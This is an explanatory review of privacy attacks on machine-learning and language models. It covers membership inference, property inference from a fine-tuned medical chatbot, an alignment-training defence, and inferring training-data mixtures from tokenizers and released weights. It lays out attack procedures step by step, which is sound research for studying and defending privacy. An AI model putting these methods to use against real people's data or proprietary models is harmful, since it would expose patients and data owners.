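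A low AUC can hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies 1 percent of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But if the members were 100,000 hospital patients, the attack would expose 1,000 of them with certainty. An attack can also have a respectable AUC without giving a reliable answer about any one person.

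False positives matter most when members are rare. If an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, a false-positive rate of 10 percent produces 990 false alarms. Even if the attack finds all 100 members, only about one in 11 of the people it flags is a member. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, was about ten times as powerful.

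### Detecting single documents in language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation to run on language models, because the attacker has to train many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each was trained on a random half of a pool of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, so members and non-members came from the same source.

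Models are typically trained on each text only once. Under those conditions, with 128 shadow models per attack, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest, so bigger models were not consistently more exposed. Doubling the shadow models to 256 made almost no difference. Repetition had a larger effect, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model with 44 million parameters was trained on half as many texts twice each.

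An outsider would struggle to do as well against a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues knew the target's design and the source of its data, and had the computing power to train over a hundred imitations of it. But their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not carry over.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured the trace of a single document more directly, in a controlled study of a model that people actually use. The study used the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, had released with its training data and the details needed to repeat the training. The researchers repeated a late stage of that training, which covers 50 billion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, each matched by source, length and how hard the documents were for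 the model to predict. For each pair, they tossed a coin to decide which document to insert into the training data in place of some of the original text. The institute's own model served as the comparison, because it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from these insertions.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. In each pair, one document was inserted into the training data once and the other was left out. Banaei and colleagues measured a document's gain by comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to its tokens. Training on a document made its tokens about 2 percent more likely on average, beyond any gain for its partner. In 85 percent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than the one left out.

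This was not enough to pick out single documents reliably. With the twin for comparison, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the attack found only 3.8 percent of members. The gains varied so much between documents that few members stood out. If someone used this attack to screen 100,000 documents, of which 200 were members, it would flag about 1,000, and only about eight of those would be members.

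The attack found some types of document much more often than others. With a separate threshold for each type, it found 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5 percent of full research papers. Correcting for the noise in each document's score and setting separate thresholds brought the overall share found to 31 percent. For research papers, the true-positive rate again rose with repetition, from 6 percent with one copy in the training data to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each rests on only about 100 pairs.

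Nobody outside the experiment would have an exact twin to compare against, but a model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. With no comparison model, the loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519, and the best of the other methods reached 0.566.

A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. By the end of the stage, documents inserted early kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect, compared with 82 percent for those inserted last. But the early documents had a larger initial effect because the training steps were bigger then, so both groups ended up about equally detectable. The further training that turned the model into a chat assistant preserved 89 percent of the average effect.

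A publisher may care less about one article than about whether a developer used its whole archive. Evidence from many documents adds up, as it does for SNPs. A test using the twin needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5 percent false-positive rate. With a model trained in a different order, it needed 14.

### An attack that needs only the model's text

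All these attacks require the probabilities that a model gives to its answers, which many companies withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the text a model writes. The attacker gives the model the first half of a document and has it write the rest, usually 50 times. For each attempt, the attacker measures how much of the real second half consists of runs of words that also appear in the model's version. The attacker then combines these scores, for example by taking the highest, and flags the document as likely training data if the result is above a threshold.

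On excerpts from 100 books, the attack had an AUC of 0.91 against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The presumed members were famous books, and the non-members were published after 2023. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, in copies and quotations, so less well-known texts may be harder to detect.

Hallinan and colleagues also tested the attack on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital might build a chatbot this way from its patients' conversations. Against the largest fine-tuned model in one of the two series they tested, the attack had an AUC of 0.85, while using the model's loss alone gave 0.92. But the non-members came from datasets that the model's developers had decided not to use, so some of the success may reflect differences between the datasets.

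### Flawed test sets and the problem of proof

Few developers disclose their training data, so researchers often have to guess which texts are members. They commonly treat texts from before a model's training as members and later ones as non-members. But older and newer texts differ in subject and style, so an attack can succeed by recognising when a text was written. Hayes and colleagues note that reported AUCs for attacks tested this way have reached about 0.8, whereas in controlled tests the attacks often barely beat guessing. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, whose classifiers beat the published attacks on several such test sets without using the model.

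Hallinan and colleagues' own results depend heavily on the test set. On one set, which compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles written after March 2024, their attack scored an AUC of 0.84 against GPT-4 and 0.83 against GPT-4o. On a harder set, which they built from old and new versions of the same article summaries, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. The difference may slightly exaggerate the flaw in the first set, because an edited summary can share many phrases with the version the model trained on.

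An attack that does well on a fair test set may still not prove that a developer used a particular text. A proof would have to show how unlikely the model's score on that text would be if the text had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to train the same model without the text, which outsiders usually cannot do. They have to compare the text with others, which may score differently for reasons unrelated to whether they were in the training data.

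Banaei and colleagues found that this error can be larger than the effect an attacker is looking for. Most of the text they added to the training data came from research papers, which made other research papers more predictable to the model too. This shift raised the predictability of papers left out of training by nearly twice as much as inclusion raised that of the added papers. A test comparing 13 left-out papers with StackExchange posts wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the same shift affects them all.

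The objection is weaker if the owner of a text plans ahead. Suppose an author writes two equally good versions of a paragraph for each of ten web pages, tosses a coin to choose which to publish, and keeps the other secret. If a model has not trained on the pages, each published version has an even chance of scoring higher than the secret one. The chance that all ten do so is 1 in 1,024, which the author can calculate without training a model. Banaei and colleagues used their own coin tosses in the same way to test whether the average effect was real. Another approach is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Hallinan and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues that this kind of evidence could allow proofs with a known rate of error.

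### Comparing two versions of a model

When a company updates a model and the old version remains available, an attacker can compare the two. In the simplest case, this is the same as differencing. If the firm in the salary example had trained a model each month that predicted only the average salary, an attacker could work out the leaver's pay from the two models, just as from the published averages.

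With a larger model, an attacker usually cannot solve for the missing record but can check a suspected one. The attacker measures the loss on that record under both versions of the model and subtracts one from the other. Some records are easier to predict than others, but this affects both losses and largely cancels out, so the difference mostly reflects the change in the training data. The record may have been added if its loss fell sharply after an update, or removed if its loss rose after a deletion.

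As in differencing, the comparison reveals more when fewer records have changed. When Banaei and colleagues compared their model with the version from before the 50-billion-token stage, the AUC rose from 0.519 to 0.603. Comparing the twins, which differed in only about 0.2 percent of the training data for that stage, gave an AUC of 0.767, and 0.962 for StackExchange posts.

In the comparison between the twins, Banaei and colleagues' own model is like a model before a deletion, and the institute's is like one retrained without the deleted documents, though the study did not test deletion itself. Retraining in a different random order would offer little protection, since it lowered the AUC only to 0.745. Asking a company to delete a record could therefore make a person easier to detect, if outsiders can still use the old model.

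Removing a single document might expose it even more. Much of the variation that hid individual documents in the experiment came from the thousands of others inserted at the same time, which would be missing if a document were deleted alone. A company could partly hide a deletion by combining it with many others in one large update.

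## What does a model's behaviour reveal about its training data as a whole?

Membership inference concerns one record at a time. Property inference means estimating a fact about a whole training dataset, such as the share of patients with a disease, from the model trained on it. Let *P*(*x*) be 1 if record *x* has the property and 0 if it does not. For a dataset of *n* records, the attacker wants to estimate

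*r* = (*P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂) + … + *P*(*xₙ*)) ÷ *n*,

which is the share of records with the property. If 450 of a hospital's 15,000 training conversations are with HIV patients, *r* is 3 percent.

Huang and colleagues point out that a hospital might want to hide that figure for fear of stigma, and that a firm might not want competitors to know that most of its customers have low incomes. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the example of a spam filter trained on a company's emails. If an outsider could tell near the end of a quarter that an unusually large share of those emails were negative, they might guess that the company was doing badly.

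None of this exposes a particular patient, customer or employee. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference may embarrass a model's producer but can hardly disclose private information about individuals. It makes an exception for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. If one participant's data come from only a few people, a fact about that dataset is nearly a fact about each of them. The argument is sound for individuals, but in the examples above the secret belongs to an organisation.

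### From speech recognition to a formal definition

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea with an example about trade secrets. In the example, a company's speech recogniser beats its rivals' because it learned from better recordings. A rival who obtains the product could try to find out what those recordings were like by training many recognisers, some on data with a suspected property and some on data without it, much like the shadow models used for membership inference. The rival then trains a "meta-classifier", which takes a model's parameters as input and predicts whether its training data had the property.

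Ateniese and colleagues used this method to detect whether a speech recogniser had learned only from speakers with Indian accents. The recogniser stores a set of numbers for each speech sound, and the meta-classifier correctly labelled 306 of 314 sets from the five most informative sounds. But the contrast in training data was extreme, and Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that nobody was likely to sell products trained on such lopsided data.

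Neural networks were harder to attack this way because reordering the neurons within a layer does not change what a network does, so two equivalent networks can have very different lists of parameters. Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared several solutions to this problem and had most success when the meta-classifier treated each layer as an unordered set of neurons. Ganju, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks*, showed why such leaks might matter for security. They attacked a model that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's activity logs, and inferred whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws.

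Suri and Evans gave the problem a formal definition, as a game between a trainer and an attacker:

1. Both know two possible distributions of data, for example emails of which 50 percent are negative and emails of which 80 percent are.
2. The trainer secretly picks one of the two at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses which distribution the trainer picked.

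If one of the two shares is zero, the attacker is testing whether the data contained any such records. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) calls this a property existence attack.

The definition also led to a stricter test of earlier results. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97 percent accuracy in distinguishing models trained on census data with 38 percent women from models trained on data with 65 percent. Suri and Evans reproduced this result with the original set-up, in which the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's, and the two kinds of dataset could also differ in size and in their share of high earners. When they removed the overlap and the other differences, accuracy fell to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which showed that the attack had mostly been detecting something other than the share of women.

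Suri and Evans also proposed a way to express how much an attack reveals. Someone who reads *m* randomly chosen training records and counts those with the property will have an average squared error of *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *m*. So an attack with a given squared error is worth

*m* = *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ (squared error)

records. If *r* is 50 percent and the attack is typically off by 10 points, it is worth 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 records. When Suri and Evans had meta-classifiers estimate shares directly, most attacks were worth between five and eleven records. The exception was a model that estimates age from X-rays of hands, where the estimate of the share of girls and women was worth about 269. Girls' and boys' bones mature at different rates, which may be why this model depended so heavily on the mix.

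### Recovering patient statistics from a medical chatbot

Many of these attacks need the model's parameters, but the text a language model writes may also resemble its training data. Huang and colleagues built a test called PropInfer to measure how much this text reveals about that data. It uses ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

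They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In "question-answering" mode, the model learns to predict only the doctor's reply, given the patient's message. In "chat-completion" mode, it learns to predict the patient's messages as well. The difference matters because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, while patients and doctors both tend to mention the illness.

For the first secret, the share of female patients, Huang and colleagues made datasets of 6,500 conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of patients were female. They made three datasets for each share, so they had nine target models for each base model and mode. For the second secret, they used 50,000 conversations and tried to recover what share were about mental disorders (5.1 percent), digestive disorders (12.7 percent) and childbirth (10.6 percent).

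In the generation attack, the attacker only needs to be able to send prompts and read replies. The attacker gives the model three opening lines from a patient and has it continue each one 2,000 times. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels the patient in each continuation as female or male. The attacker discards unclear cases and calculates the female share of the rest.

The word-frequency attack uses shadow models, and requires the attacker to know the base model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset, and to have similar conversations to train on:

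1. The attacker fine-tunes five or six shadow models at each of seven female shares, from 20 to 80 percent.
2. Each shadow model generates about 100,000 texts per opening, and the attacker counts how many contain each word.
3. The attacker keeps the words whose frequency best tracks the female share, and trains a small model to predict the share from those frequencies.
4. The attacker counts the same words in the target model's output and reads off the prediction.

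The table gives the average error in estimating the share of female patients, in percentage points, across the nine target models. The "asking" column gives the error from asking the model what percentage of its patients were female.

| Base model | Trained to predict | Asking | Generation attack | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Replies only | 15.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama-1 | Whole conversations | 16.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
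| Pythia | Replies only | no answer | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Pythia | Whole conversations | no answer | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | Replies only | 13.0 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3 | Whole conversations | 12.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

An attacker who always guessed 50 percent would be off by 20, 0 and 20 points at the three shares, or 13.3 on average. Both attacks do far better than this against models trained on whole conversations. By Suri and Evans's measure, the generation attack on Llama-3 reveals as much as several hundred randomly chosen conversations would. Against models trained only on replies, the generation attack does worse than guessing 50 percent, and word frequencies give some information about the two Llama models but almost none about Pythia. Asking the model directly reveals almost nothing about the share.

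### Why more samples do not always help

Suppose an attacker collects 1,000 conversations from a model and 640 of them concern women. The estimate is 64 percent. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. With 4,000 conversations the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and with 100,000 to 0.15. Huang and colleagues found that 500 conversations were enough to bring the average error on Llama-3 below 2 points when it had trained on whole conversations.

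Generating more samples gives a more precise estimate of the share of women in the model's output, but that share may differ from the one in its training data. Before any fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, Llama-1 generated text about women 64.2 percent of the time. When it was fine-tuned only on the replies from a dataset with 30 percent women, the attack still estimated about 66.5 percent. With 70 percent women, the attack was off by only 1.5 points, but only because the true share happened to be close to what the model generated before fine-tuning. An attacker who counted 640 women in 1,000 generated conversations could be attacking a model trained on 30 percent women, and the estimate would still be 34 points off after generating 100,000 more.

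Word frequencies help here because the shadow models start from the same base model and so inherit the same tendency. The attacker learns from them how the output changes with the female share of the training data. In models trained only on replies, the most useful words for Llama-1 included "ovaries", "spotting" and "scanty", which also come up in doctors' answers. For Llama-3 they included "cigarette" and "squats", whose link to sex is less obvious. These words are weaker signals than the pronouns in whole conversations, where the frequency of "his" had a correlation of −0.96 with the female share.

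When a model has learned whole conversations, there is little bias left to correct, and simple counting usually works better than the word-frequency attack. About half of all generated conversations may concern women, but many informative words are rare, so their frequencies are harder to measure. The word-frequency attack also has only about 40 shadow models to learn from.

The results for diagnoses fit the same explanation. The table shows the generation attack's average error, in percentage points, on the fine-tuned model and on the base model.

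| Base model | Training | Mental disorders (5.1%) | Digestive disorders (12.7%) | Childbirth (10.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama-1 | Replies only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-1 | Whole conversations | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Pythia | Before fine-tuning | 1.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Pythia | Replies only | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Pythia | Whole conversations | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
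| Llama-3 | Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3 | Replies only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 | Whole conversations | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Training on replies alone now leaks more, because the doctor's reply usually reveals the diagnosis. The attack still works poorly for childbirth. The subject came up in only 0.28 percent of Llama-3's conversations before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have discouraged it. Fine-tuning on whole conversations raised this to roughly 6 percent, still well short of 10.6 percent.

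A small error is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the property is rare. Pythia's error of 1.9 percentage points on mental disorders is more than a third of the true share, and no smaller than the error from the model before it had seen any of the data.

### Training the model to hide the share

A model's owner could try to stop its generated text from revealing overall shares in the training data, such as the percentage of women. Differential privacy would do little, because it leaves those shares visible. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, June 2026) proposes using alignment training instead. Developers normally use alignment training after other training to make a model's responses more helpful or less harmful. In this defence, the owner chooses a target share, such as 50 percent women, and trains the fine-tuned model until its output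 matches the target.

They tried two standard methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In DPO, the owner has the model generate conversations and pairs those about women with those about men. If women are under-represented, the conversation about a woman is preferred in every pair, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. In GRPO, the model generates a batch of 500 conversations, and those about the under-represented sex earn a reward. The owner measures the share again in every round and stops when it is within 3 points of the target.

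Both methods directly change the figure that the generation attack measures. Huang and colleagues argue that the methods should also weaken the word-frequency attack. If "her" is common in conversations about women, changing the number of such conversations changes the frequency of "her". Their argument assumes that alignment training mostly changes the mix of conversations and leaves the wording within each kind mostly unchanged.

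They tested the defence on Llama-1 models trained on versions of the ChatDoctor data with 30, 50 or 70 percent women. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for models trained on whole conversations. The last column gives a score, at most 1, for how closely the model's answers to 500 new medical questions resemble a doctor's.

| Defence | Generation attack | Word frequencies | Answer quality |
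|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Rebalanced training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| More or less random word choice | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Attacker always guesses 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | – |

Alignment training stopped the generation attack without making the answers noticeably worse, and training with DPO took less than half an hour on two graphics processors. But the word-frequency attack still did clearly better than guessing. Rebalancing the training data before fine-tuning stopped both attacks without lowering quality on this dataset, so alignment is mainly useful to owners who have already trained a model and don't want to start again.

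DPO seems to have overshot its 50 percent target, so that models trained mostly on men wrote slightly more about women, and the reverse. The estimates were on average only 4.3 points from 50 percent. Always guessing 50 percent would be wrong by about 13 points, so estimates this close to 50 can be wrong by at most about 17, and only if nearly all of them fall on the opposite side of 50 from the truth. The actual error was 17.4 points. An attacker who suspected this could infer that the training data leaned the opposite way from the estimate, so the high error under DPO is also less reassuring than it looks.

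Word counts on new prompts gave a similar result. Huang and colleagues tried four openings not used in the alignment training, such as "Hi doctor, I have a health concern." Without a defence, the frequency of "his" fell as the share of women in the training data rose, with a correlation of −0.93. After DPO, the correlation was +0.54. The word "her" kept a correlation of about 0.9 in both cases, so the output still contained a strong clue to the original share of women.

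On these new prompts, the generation attack's average error was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. GRPO did worst on a prompt asking the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns, where it raised the error only from 2.6 to 4.6 points. A defence trained on a few known openings may therefore give only partial protection against others.

The study's second dataset, a set of medical calculation problems, is a weak test of the defence. The secret was how often a particular kidney formula appeared, which was 3, 5 or 7 percent of the time. For models trained on whole problems without a defence, the generation attack was off by 1.0 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 1.3 from always guessing 5 percent, so there was little leakage for the defence to remove.

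The choice of target can also reveal the secret. For the kidney formula, Huang and colleagues chose a target of 5 percent because that was its natural share in the dataset. In another experiment they steered two diagnoses towards 5 percent, and the true share of mental disorders was 5.1 percent. DPO reduced the attacker's error on that diagnosis from 2.9 points to 0.6. A target taken from the owner's own records would reveal the secret, but one taken from public figures would reveal nothing new, since the output would be the same whatever the training data contained.

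Two important attacks remain untested. The attacker's shadow models had been fine-tuned but not aligned. An attacker who knew about the defence could align them too, and learn what traces remain. The study also did not test an attacker who has the model's parameters, like the one in Ateniese and colleagues' work. The owner also has to decide in advance which facts to hide, and related facts may still reveal them. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) gives the example of a data owner who removes all the records of people with diabetes. The ages of the remaining patients may still hint at how common the disease was.

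Huang and colleagues note that developers could use the same method to hide something that ought to be public, such as a demographic bias in the training data.

### What the attacker must know, and whether larger models leak too

The generation attack requires little knowledge. The attacker must have a property in mind, know roughly what kind of text the model trained on, and find an opening prompt that makes the model produce more of that text. This last step may be hard with a commercial chatbot trained only to answer, since it may generate a patient based on its general tendencies instead of its fine-tuning data. The attacker also can't easily tell which kind of training the developer used, so they can't easily tell whether an estimate of 64 percent is within 2 points of the true figure or off by more than 30.

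The word-frequency attack requires far more of the attacker. In PropInfer, the attacker's conversations came from the same collection as the target's and differed only in the share of women. Huang and colleagues did not run this attack on the diagnoses because matching the data for several properties at once was too difficult, and a rival hospital would face the same problem. The attack can also depend on knowing the base model. When they used Llama-3 shadow models to attack Llama-1 models trained on replies, the error at the 30 and 70 percent shares rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, the same as always guessing 50 percent. The mismatch made little difference for models trained on whole conversations.

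Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since a determined competitor could afford enough of it. Each fine-tuning run took one and a half to three hours on two graphics processors, so the whole attack needs several hundred processor-hours, mostly to generate text.

Nobody has shown that these attacks work on the largest commercial models. The experiments used models with up to about 8 billion parameters, each trained for several passes over a single narrow dataset, and most of the evidence comes from ChatDoctor. A company that adapts a small open model to its own customer conversations has a similar setup, but the developer of a general assistant mixes many sources and then gives the model extensive alignment training. Half an hour of such training moved the share of women by up to 20 points, so ordinary alignment could unintentionally blur or distort these shares.

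Stronger models may also need less fine-tuning, and a hospital that can use a model unchanged has no training data of its own that the model could leak. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, already answered medical questions so well that fine-tuning it on ChatDoctor brought no meaningful improvement.

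## What do released weights, tokenizers and API outputs reveal about how a model was built?

Developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose the models' size or training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, training data and training method. Such facts are hard to estimate from the text a general assistant generates, but developers also release things that depend more directly on the design or the data. Customers pay by the token, so many companies publish the tokenizer used to count tokens. Some publish a model's weights, which are its parameters. An API, the interface through which other software uses a model, may return numerical scores along with the text.

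### How a tokenizer records frequencies

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, because a language model works with numbers instead of letters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share a list of about 200,000. Most developers build the list with byte-pair encoding, or BPE:

1. The program splits the training text into words, and the words into bytes, which in English are single characters.
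2. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and merges the most frequent pair into a new token.
3. It replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text, counts again, and merges the next pair.
4. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair in the tokenizer's training text, they merge into the token "th", which a later merge may join to "e". The tokenizer has to apply the merges to new text in the same order, so anyone who has it can see which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is common in computer code and rare in prose, so the training text must have contained a lot of code.

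### From the order of merges to the training mixture

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate what share of a tokenizer's training text came from each language or type of source. Suppose a tokenizer learned only from English prose and code, in unknown proportions. An attacker takes a sample of each and counts three pairs. The numbers here are invented:

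| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 40 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| "i" and "n" | 20 | 15 |

If *x* is the share of code, then per 1,000 characters of the mixture the semicolon pair occurs 40*x* times, "t" and "h" 30 − 20*x* times, and "i" and "n" 20 − 5*x* times. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, 40*x* is at least 30 − 20*x*, so code makes up at least 50 percent. If it merged "t" and "h" next, 30 − 20*x* is at least 20 − 5*x*, so code makes up at most 67 percent. These two merges put the share of code between 50 and 67 percent, and a real tokenizer has many thousands more merges that can narrow the range.

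With *n* categories, let α₁ to αₙ be their shares and *f*ᵢ(*p*) the frequency of pair *p* in category *i* after all the earlier merges. If the next merge joined pair *m*, then for every other pair *p*,

α₁*f*₁(*m*) + … + αₙ*f*ₙ(*m*) ≥ α₁*f*₁(*p*) + … + αₙ*f*ₙ(*p*).

The attacker's samples are not the real training text, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. A linear program, the same tool that Cohen and Nissim used against Diffix, finds the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount. There can be tens of billions of inequalities, so the solver starts with a few and adds those that its current answer violates. Solving for a commercial tokenizer's shares can take up to a day.

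To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers on random mixtures in each of several settings. The table converts their results into a typical error per category, in percentage points. The middle column shows the error for a simpler method, which assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens in each category.

| Mixture of | Random guessing | Counting tokens | Order of merges |
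|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 5 types of source, such as books and web pages | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

Source types are the hardest to separate because books and web pages in English use mostly the same words. The method also depends on having samples that resemble the training data. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from less than 0.02 points to 1.7. An attacker who studies a commercial tokenizer has a similar problem because they don't know the developer's exact sources.

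In 2024 Hayase and colleagues used the method to estimate that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on data that was 99 percent English, which fits OpenAI's description of its data as web pages filtered for English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which GPT-4 also used, they estimated 63 percent code and only 3 percent text in languages other than English. Their estimate for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39 percent non-English text, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1 percent of the data. For the tokenizer of Anthropic's first two generations of Claude, they estimated 58 percent code, 39 percent English and 4 percent other languages. Anthropic switched to a new tokenizer for Claude 3 and did not publish it.

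### When the tokenizer's data differ from the model's

These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that the training data for its first Llama model was 4.5 percent books and 82 percent general web pages. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 23 percent books and 11 percent web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate collection with more books. Some of the gap may be error, because source types are hard to separate and the method is less accurate on tokenizers like Llama's, which start from characters instead of bytes.

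Developers sometimes borrow parts of other companies' tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer has about 128,000 merges, but Meta copied the first 100,000 from GPT-3.5's, so those reflect text that OpenAI chose. An estimated 48 percent of the text behind the merges that Meta added was non-English. Meta reported that non-English text made up a little over 5 percent of the model's training data. An outsider who used the added merges to estimate that share would have overestimated it by a factor of about nine.

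### Finding a single website in a tokenizer

A tokenizer can also reveal whether its training text included a particular website. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, cite the token "davidjl" in OpenAI's vocabularies, which comes from a Reddit username. A string that rare becomes a token only if some source repeats it often. Suppose a string needs 600 occurrences to enter the vocabulary, and it appears 300 times on one website and 400 times everywhere else. It will become a token only if the training text includes that website.

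Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, used this idea to infer whether a website was in a tokenizer's training text. The attacker trains shadow tokenizers on similar data, identifies the tokens that few of them contain, and measures how much of the website's text the target tokenizer encodes with those tokens. They tested the attack on 4,133 websites, half of which were in the target's training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.771 for the best attack by Tong and colleagues. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it found 37 percent of the included websites. Smaller vocabularies leaked less, with an AUC of 0.750 at 80,000 tokens, because they contain fewer rare strings. The order of merges hardly matters for this attack, although data mixture inference depends on it.

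The researchers had trained all the target tokenizers themselves, so they knew the right answers. Nobody outside the companies can check such inferences for a commercial tokenizer. The same problem limits *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examined the roughly 1,650 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters. It classed 47 percent of them as "polluted", mostly phrases from online gambling and pornography, and found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's older vocabulary.

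Zhang and colleagues also estimated that about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data came from pages related to one Japanese adult film actress. Tokens that enter the vocabulary earlier tend to be more frequent, so the researchers measured this relationship on public datasets and applied it to GPT-4o. When they added pages related to the actress to a public dataset, similar tokens appeared, which makes the estimate plausible but cannot confirm it.

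### What the weights of gpt-oss revealed

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives exact figures for the models' design, but describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. It also says that OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially about biological hazards.

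The following month, a researcher posted an analysis of the weights, looking for more clues. For each token in its vocabulary, a model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. The norm of an embedding is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. An embedding of two numbers, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5. In gpt-oss, each embedding has 2,880 numbers. These numbers start out random and change during training, so an unusual norm may be a clue to how training affected that token.

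About 936 tokens had norms near 2, while the highest norms were above 240. Nearly all the low-norm tokens were reserved tokens or stray bytes, which probably never appeared in training. English tokens with very high norms included "code", "accordingly" and "thereby", and the researcher suggested that training might have ended with exercises in reasoning about code. The non-English tokens with the highest norms included Chinese phrases advertising gambling and adult websites, and words in less common languages such as Abkhaz. The researcher had expected rare tokens to have low norms and did not determine why these were high.

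Some of these tokens were glitch tokens, which a model handles wrongly because it rarely or never saw them in training. They can arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, but GPT-5 shares its main vocabulary with gpt-oss, so the researcher could use gpt-oss's open weights to find tokens to try on GPT-5.

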